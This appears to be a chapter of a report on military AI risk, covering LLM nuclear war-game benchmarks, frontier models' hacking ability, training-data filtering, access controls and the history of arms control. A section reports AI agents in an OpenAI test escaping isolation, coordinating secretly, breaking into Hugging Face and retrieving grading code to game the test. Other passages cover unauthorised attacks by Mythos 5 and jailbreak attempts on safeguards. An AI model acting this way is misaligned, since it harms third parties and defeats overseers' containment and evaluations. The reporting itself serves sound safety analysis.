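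The second, much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

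Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference between their results. A whole game also gives a model more chances to choose nuclear use than a single answer does. A model with a 2% chance of choosing it at each of 20 independent decisions would do so at least once in 33% of games (1 − 0.98²⁰). That is still far below 95%, and the remaining difference presumably comes from the scoring, the scenarios and the opponents' escalation.

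Small changes affected the answers too. When the country was North Korea, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time, compared with 10% when it was the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied the language in which models reasoned. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models in that study recommended nuclear strikes far less often in Japanese than in English.

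### From a game to a command post

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that war games between language models show how models behave but reveal very little about how people would fight. They suspect that models escalate partly because of the texts they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length but seldom explain how to accept a defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

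Their objection is right about human decisions, but the games are still useful because models' behavior becomes part of the decision if officers ask them for advice. The most useful finding about that advice is probably how inconsistent it was. Jensen and colleagues asked each model each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite recommendation.

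Nobody has shown that such advice would change what a real commander does. An officer might ignore a reckless suggestion, or might follow it because there was no time to check. Rivera and colleagues worry that people who rely on a model's advice will come to approve it with little thought, so that in practice the model's output would determine the decision. Experiments with teams of people and models would test this better than games in which models play every role.

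Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, writes that several countries already use AI decision-support systems in war to analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. By 2023 the Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning, and it later used Claude to support operations against Iran. Little public information exists about how much weight commanders give to these systems. Panda and Reddie consider it safer to use models to support war games with human players, for instance by writing scenarios, suggesting how an adversary might respond and analysing the transcripts afterwards.

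### Pledges to keep people in control

Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. These pledges address the first of the six dangers and cover the countries with nearly all the world's warheads.

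The pledges do little about the other five. A president can keep the pledge while having only a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning and accepting the option that another AI system recommends. A government can also keep it while its AI-guided drones follow a rival's submarines. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have not produced binding rules that would cover these cases.

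The pledges are also hard to enforce. Congress has not passed the AI Guardrails Act, which would turn the American pledge into law. Outsiders cannot inspect a country's nuclear command system, and could not easily judge its software even if they were allowed in. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The pledges are still worth having, because countries give up almost nothing by making them and they make it harder for a general to argue for automatic launch.

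### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

People have nearly started nuclear wars without AI. In 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite warning system to report five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. AI that compared data from many sensors might recognise such errors sooner and give leaders more time. Supporters also argue that AI can handle more information than human staff and is less likely to act out of fear or anger.

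Suppose a real attack happened on one day in 100,000, and a warning system detected every attack but also gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000. It would give about 100 false alarms for each real one. If AI reduced false alarms to one day in 100,000, only about half of all alarms would be false. That would be a great improvement, but officers who had almost never seen a false alarm might be much quicker to believe one.

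Developers would also have to train warning systems largely on simulations, because there is almost no data from real attacks. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, a judgement about strategy rather than sensor readings. Maas and colleagues add that extra safety systems can make a complicated system harder to understand and so raise the overall risk.

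The argument for AI is strongest when AI gives people a second opinion on an alarm and they have time to consider it. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can wait, because it could still retaliate after an attack. The benefit disappears if the government uses the faster analysis to give itself less time to decide.

### How much of this needs frontier models

Military use of AI could credibly contribute to a catastrophe, mainly through nuclear war. Drone swarms add little to that risk for now. The war games are good evidence that language models give unreliable advice about nuclear crises, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability of war. Nobody has a sound estimate of how much AI adds to the existing danger from nuclear weapons.

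Much of this risk does not depend on frontier models. Perimeter ran on 1980s Soviet technology, and software that recognises people in drone footage or submarines in sonar recordings can be far narrower than a chatbot. Pausing the training of larger models would not remove these dangers. Governments could reduce them without slowing civilian AI by keeping unreliable software out of warning and command systems and giving leaders more time to decide.

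Frontier models matter more for crisis advice, convincing fakes and attacks on computer networks. Governments can choose not to take a model's advice in a nuclear crisis, but they have less control over fakes and cyberattacks, because even people outside any army can produce both with a model built for civilian customers.

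## Claude Mythos and Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking ability in civilian models, and attempts to remove it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model, was so good at breaking into computers that the company would not sell it to the public. In October the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model that it planned to let anyone download. Both cases bear on whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. If they can't, it will be hard to hold back AI for cyberwarfare without also slowing civilian AI.

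### Why good programmers make good hackers

A software vulnerability is a mistake that lets someone make a program do something its developers did not intend. A person or a model finds one by reading code closely for places where the developers' assumptions fail, much as programmers do when looking for ordinary bugs. Exploiting the mistake, which means using it to take control of a machine, is often harder. The attacker plans, writes code, sees it fail and tries something else. Breaking into a whole network requires doing this many times in a row.

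Small gains in reliability matter a lot in tasks that long. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps. A model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time, with no second tries, would complete about 3% of its attacks (0.9³²). At 95% per step it would complete 19%, and at 99% it would complete 72%. These figures are only an illustration, because real models can retry and some steps are much harder than others. But they show how a company that makes its model slightly better at everything could also make it a capable hacker without intending to.

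Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that its skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. In one experiment, the company's previous best model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. AISI also thinks that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

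A model can still get a lot of training in hacking without anyone planning it. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot examined its own training material and found texts about hacking and exercises in finding flaws that had got in unnoticed. The same may be true of other companies' models. If so, part of their hacking skill comes from particular material that a developer could remove. The rest comes from general programming ability, which customers pay for.

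Military funding seems to have had little to do with Mythos Preview's hacking ability. In 2016 DARPA held a contest between programs built specifically to attack and repair software without human help, but Mythos Preview came out of commercial work on a general-purpose model.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own products before anyone else had a model as good. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million of free use. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system known for its security. Software maintainers badly needed this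 head start because, at the announcement, they had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found.

Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating to promote its product. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of skill at exploiting software flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

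The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search at the time, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

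If that is right, the restriction mostly held back the ability to exploit flaws. That was sensible, because attackers need a working exploit, while defenders can often repair a flaw without one. But it also hinders defenders, because trying to exploit a suspected flaw is a good way to find out whether it is real.

Similar abilities soon reached the market despite the restriction. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks this comparison was too generous to GPT-5.5, because it used an early version of Mythos Preview and tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Still, the release of GPT-5.5 did not cause a cyber catastrophe, which is some evidence against the most alarming predictions about models at that level.

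### The British tests

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It later became the first to complete an attack on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, again in three of ten attempts. The second result is more relevant to catastrophic risk than a break-in at an office, because industrial control systems run power stations and other essential infrastructure. But no one was defending either network.

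AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does secret commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, which had a chain of weaknesses for models to find, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave a model only the goal of taking control of the research department's computers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

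On 1 December, AISI announced that two had.

| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its success rate on this network is at least 78% with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12)). Both Astra models also did original security research during their runs, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

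The network was easier to attack than AISI intended because a mistake in its set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords. Some standard Windows protections were off, the software lacked the latest security patches, and automatic defences ran with no staff to respond to them. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought Zero Energy might be better protected than many real company networks.

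Some of these caveats would matter less if the attacker were an army. A state that trained or stole a model would not have to get past a company's safeguards, and it could have skilled people work with the model. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test may understate what an intelligence agency could do with them. But the targets a state would most want to attack usually have staff watching for intruders, and the test does not show how the models would perform against them.

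The low cost makes it less likely that the most dangerous cyberattacks will remain too expensive for criminals. Few armed groups can afford a missile, but almost any could afford $168. These groups would still need a model without safeguards.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule this out. The Zero Energy results fit the definition closely, although the target was a simulation.

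### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI, on 19 July five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed some of the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

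OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate, and members of Congress responded with bills to pause frontier development.

This was a serious but temporary loss of control. It happened at a commercial company, during a test meant to measure the danger, and no army had asked for the attack. OpenAI's carelessness only partly explains it, because government testers had similar trouble. AISI disclosed that during one of its routine tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain (software that other programs depend on).

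An army that tested hacking agents would face the same problem, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about it. METR could investigate OpenAI and a state could sue it, whereas the officials responsible for a classified test might be the only people who knew it had gone wrong. This is a reason to take the exemption route seriously, though no such military incident is publicly known.

### Washington's response

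President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and its measures are mostly voluntary. Federal agencies had until 1 August to design a system in which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. They also had to create a secret test for deciding which models the system covered. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government could get access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require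 licences for AI models.

Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreigner, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. It had just released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5 to a smaller group. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody.

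The controls on Fable 5 are well documented. Anthropic announced them the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later confirmed when questioned in Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision, and said they did not have to.

The justification is less certain. Officials had apparently heard that researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, and that GPT-5.5 could do the same without a bypass. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

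The letter relied partly on a rule meant to keep American technology away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave that worry some factual basis. But nobody had used such a rule before to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department had also said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet did not count as exporting it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

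On 26 June the government let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved customers, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls on both of Anthropic's models. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

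Pre-release review is therefore formally voluntary, but a developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product overnight has a strong reason to volunteer. The government tried to keep the models from foreign armies and spies by controlling who could use them, but it did not try to remove their hacking ability. Memorandum 11, which Trump signed between the order and the letter, pushed America's own armed forces and spies to adopt such models quickly. *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) treats the two policies as complementary. They are complementary for a government that wants to win a cyberwar, but they do not address the risks of America's own military using these models.

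### What Moonshot removed

Developers can't restrict access to an open-weight model once they have published its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. A developer who wants an open-weight model to lack a dangerous skill therefore has to keep the skill out before publishing the weights.

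Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October with a plan to publish the weights by 4 November. It removed hacking material from the model's training text and practice exercises but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, according to The Next Web.

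Removing the hacking training lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of its 57.5-point gain over its predecessor. The removal looks somewhat more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. It may have mattered most on the hardest tasks, where failure is most desirable. Even so, the model remained far better at hacking than an earlier Moonshot model that had not undergone such a removal. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, most likely general programming skill.

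Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard rises whenever another company releases a model that is better at hacking, so Moonshot could meet it while publishing more dangerous models every year. The standard also doesn't measure how quickly a user could restore the missing skill by training the published model on hacking material. Such training costs little compared with building a model from nothing, and an army would have both the experts and the material.

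### "Deep Ignorance"

Removal has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained without text about biological threats would continue to lack knowledge of them. The researchers came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open models.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and varied how strictly they filtered the training data. The filter first used a list of specialist terms to flag suspicious documents. In the more selective version, a small language model then classified each flagged document as dangerous or harmless, so that harmless articles using the same terms could stay. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

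They then gave the models multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons, as a stand-in for the most dangerous facts. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions that a model could not answer from clues in the wording. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

Next they tried to undo the filtering by training the models on as many as 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, across 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training often fail within a few dozen steps. The filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best of these safeguards.

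These results are impressive, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion parameters, is more than 400 times larger than the models tested. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers gave it to them, so a model with a search engine could make up for the filtering if the information was online. And answering questions about pathogens is very different from making one in a laboratory, so the tests could overstate or understate the danger.

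Whether removed abilities stay removed may also depend on the kind of model. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. Filtering removed the targeted abilities and left the others intact, but the removal did not necessarily survive further training. A determined group with suitable data might therefore be able to reverse it.

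### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of facts that scientists learned through experiments, such as how a particular pathogen spreads or survives. A model that has not read about the experiments usually can't deduce the results. They are more like telephone numbers, which have to be looked up, than sums, which anyone who has learned arithmetic can work out. The relevant documents are also fairly few and use distinctive words.

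A program's code contains most of what a model needs to find a flaw in it, so a model that understands code well enough can find the flaw without having read anything about hacking. Removing the skill completely would mean removing the ability to follow what a program does and notice when it goes wrong, and nobody would buy a programming assistant without that ability. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that the improvements that helped Mythos Preview repair flaws also helped it exploit them.

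Moonshot's results and *Deep Ignorance* are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because they also differ in model size, how thoroughly the data was filtered and how hard the tests were. A fairer experiment would filter both subjects out of the same large model's training data.

Some dangerous abilities in biology depend on general skills, while some in computing depend on specific facts. The drug-design system that researchers turned towards chemical weapons in 2022 needed no secret recipe, because it could predict which molecules were toxic. Every developer of medicines wants to know that, so filtering would have been as awkward there as it is for hacking. In computing, a developer could probably remove facts about the weaknesses of a particular weapon system or power station without making its model worse at programming.

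This affects how far governments can separate military from civilian AI. Arms control scholars use "distinguishability" to mean how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart. Hacking has very low distinguishability, because a company checking its own software and an army attacking someone else's use the same ability.

### Restricting access instead

A developer that can't remove a skill can still restrict who uses it. Since October, Anthropic has had three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks on those who qualify. Unlike removing the skill, this lets defenders keep the model's full ability, and Anthropic can watch for abuse and change its rules. For Fable 5, it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

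Before the launch, several groups, including the American government and AISI, spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. Monitoring could catch an attacker who did, but not a thief who copied the weights.

The biggest weakness of restricted access is that it depends on other developers being behind. AISI found that recent open-weight models roughly matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. AISI warned that the comparison did not predict how quickly open models would match larger jumps like Mythos Preview's. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in a later test on The Last Ones, Moonshot's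 earlier Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. That gap was still large, but Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports a British forecast that open-weight models could match the Astra models' hacking ability in 2027.

A delay of a few months helps if defenders use it. An attacker who finds a software flaw in November can't use it against a company that fixed it in May. Hospitals and water companies with old equipment may need years, and some of their systems can't be repaired at all, so restricting access delays the danger without giving them time to do much about it. A company could also combine restricted access with filtering, by filtering biological threats out of every version of its model and reserving the strongest hacking version for defenders.

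Governments might try to extend the delay through trade rules. In October, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and to restrict exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. If publishing a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro counted as exporting it, the rules could stop Chinese companies from releasing the open-weight models that are best at hacking. The rules would not stop these companies from supplying the Chinese government.

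The methods that companies use have the same gap. Moonshot needed an unfiltered version of its model to measure what filtering had achieved, and that version scored 90.5%. If the company kept it, China's armed forces could ask for it. Anthropic and OpenAI also have versions of their models without the public safeguards, and AISI used such versions of OpenAI's models in its tests. Filtering and restricted access can keep dangerous abilities from most of the public for a while, but they do little to stop a government from getting those abilities when its own companies build the models.

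## The 1946 plan for atomic energy, and why dual-use technology is hard to control

In 1946 American officials faced a problem with atomic energy much like the one hacking ability poses now, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Their plan to control it failed, but governments later controlled nuclear technology fairly well and biological weapons badly. The reasons for that difference help show which parts of military AI governments could control without holding back civilian AI.

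### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how countries could jointly control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity agency and chaired the group; Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb; and three company executives. After about seven weeks, the consultants concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that a ban on atomic weapons would not make anyone safe if it relied on inspection alone. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

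The consultants' main objection was that a peaceful programme and a weapons programme follow the same steps for most of their course. If a treaty let countries run their own plants, inspectors would have to work out each plant's real purpose. A single plant for enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction) might need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Good scientists would not want such a job, and inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind and be unable to look for factories that worked on principles they had never heard of. Countries that suspected one another of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

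The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants. No country or company could legally do the same work, so inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions. A national uranium mine would break the rules whatever its owner meant to do with the ore, so inspectors could raise the alarm as soon as they found one.

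The consultants counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb, or could do so after small changes. The problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. Only the authority would mine uranium, enrich it, run reactors that made plutonium and study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, under some supervision, generate electricity with "denatured" fuel. This fuel contains extra material that makes it useless in a bomb until someone removes it. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one of these power reactors might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

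This would have greatly restricted civilian industry. Dangerous reactors had to make the fuel for the safe ones, so the authority's own plants would have produced about half of all atomic power. The consultants were also too optimistic about denaturing. Diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium does make it useless in a bomb, but in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which is impure in much the same way as denatured plutonium. Barnard and colleagues did warn that the line between safe and dangerous activities would "not stay fixed", and they wanted the authority to keep redrawing it.

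The plan was conceivable only because uranium is unusual. No other natural material can sustain a chain reaction, rich deposits are uncommon, and in 1946 hardly any ordinary businesses needed it. The consultants admitted that control would be far harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

### Why the plan failed

American and Soviet leaders never agreed to create the authority, so nobody found out whether it would have worked. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that Baruch kept most of the plan but insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they distrusted Moscow. According to the Carnegie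 Endowment (2005), the United States offered to eliminate its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other country was able to build one.

The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, would therefore have had to accept outside control while America was still armed. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to check compliance afterward. That would have required the United States to give up its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any.

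A better order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's archive, some of which seem to show Soviet flexibility. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser complained that his country seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin agreed to add international inspection to the Soviet proposal. But Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before the American plan existed, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Americans did not consider major concessions either, because they saw the bomb as their answer to the Soviet troops in Europe.

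The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that Gromyko still objected to the loss of the veto. The plan had failed by early 1947 because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

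The plan's failure is thus weak evidence that dual-use technology is impossible to control. It is much better evidence that rivalry can block an agreement, since two governments that each thought a weapon vital to their security would not give it up for a well-designed inspection scheme. An agreement on AI between the United States and China could fail over the same question of who goes first. Whichever country thought it was ahead would want proof of the other's compliance before it stopped, and the other would not want to let inspectors in until the leader had stopped.

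### Nuclear safeguards and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left uranium enrichment under national control, which the consultants had called hopeless. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian plants. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power stations use fuel with 3–5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. A sample from a plant's pipes can therefore reveal that the plant has enriched uranium further than any power station needs.

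The measurement gives less warning than those percentages suggest. About one in every 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. To reach 5%, a plant has to remove roughly 120 of the other 139 atoms, and to get from there to 90%, it has to remove only about 19 more. This simplifies the physics, but a country with a stockpile of power-station fuel has already done most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb.

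The safeguards have also sometimes failed. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who were visiting its declared sites, and its full extent became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, dozens of countries have run reactors and only nine have nuclear weapons. Alliances and American pressure explain part of that record, but inspections also let countries show their neighbours that they were not building a bomb.

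Biological weapons have no equivalent of the enrichment level. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a flask of anthrax bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The convention provides no inspectors to check. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992.

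*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* lists three reasons why decades of talks have not added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention: many governments and companies are involved, the ability to do the research has spread around the world, and most of the research has both civilian and military uses. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because inspectors might learn the secrets of drug companies and of its own biological defence work.

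### Detection and disclosure

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory in 2023 that accounts for both outcomes. An arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to catch the other cheating, but not so much that it exposes unrelated secrets. They argue that two features of a technology determine how much these two requirements conflict.

Cheating is harder to detect when the military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart. If they look alike, come from the same factories, operate in the same places or take little time to convert, satellites and spies are not enough. Inspectors have to enter facilities more often and with more access.

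Integration is how deeply a technology is built into both the civilian economy and the armed forces. High integration makes inspections more harmful to the country that allows them. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about tanks or aircraft, but one in a drone factory might learn how a company makes its best batteries, how many military drones the country could produce in a war, and where to bomb to stop production.

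An example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose 100 companies each run a large data centre, and one is secretly breaking an agreement. From outside, its data centre looks suspicious, but so do 20 innocent ones. To be sure of catching the cheat, inspectors have to enter all 21, so 20 honest companies have to show foreigners their work. If the cheat's data centre were the only one that looked suspicious, inspectors could leave the honest companies alone.

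The theory gives four combinations, with different prospects for an agreement.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since about 1970 | Agreements with few or restricted inspections, as with warships |
| Low distinguishability | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements, as with drones and cyber weapons |

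Vaynman and Volpe checked these predictions against 24 weapons technologies. The most persuasive cases are those where the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from well-known launch pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

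By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle included in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, and three rounds of talks failed.

These histories fit the theory well but don't prove it. Relations between the superpowers improved and then worsened over the same years, and Vaynman and Volpe rated each technology by their own judgment. They predict that AI will fall into the dead zone and that the obstacles to controlling it will be insurmountable. But their study excluded technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve one, such as microprocessors. Much military AI fits that description, so their prediction goes beyond the cases they tested.

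### Six things on the two scales

The table applies the theory to six things a treaty might try to control. Vaynman and Volpe rated nuclear technology, biotechnology and drones as whole categories, while the AI ratings are a judgement based on their reasoning.

| | Distinguishability | Integration | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | High for the material, low for the plant | Low | The enrichment level |
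| Biological agents | Low | High, mostly in civilian work | Little, without seeing company secrets |
| Armed drones | Low for small ones, higher for large ones | High | Warheads and launch equipment |
| AI chips | Low | Very high | How many there are and where |
| A training run | Low | High | Its size, but hardly its purpose |
| A finished model | Very low | Very high | Its behaviour in tests |

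Chips are the most promising target for controls on AI. Unlike uranium, chips in general have many everyday uses, including in phones, cars and washing machines. But the most advanced ones depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them. Tracking these chips could reveal who has the means to train such a model, but not whether the owner wants a medical assistant or a military planner, and a single general-purpose model could serve as both.

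A finished model is much harder to control. It is a set of files that someone can copy without anyone noticing, and a hospital and an army can run identical copies.

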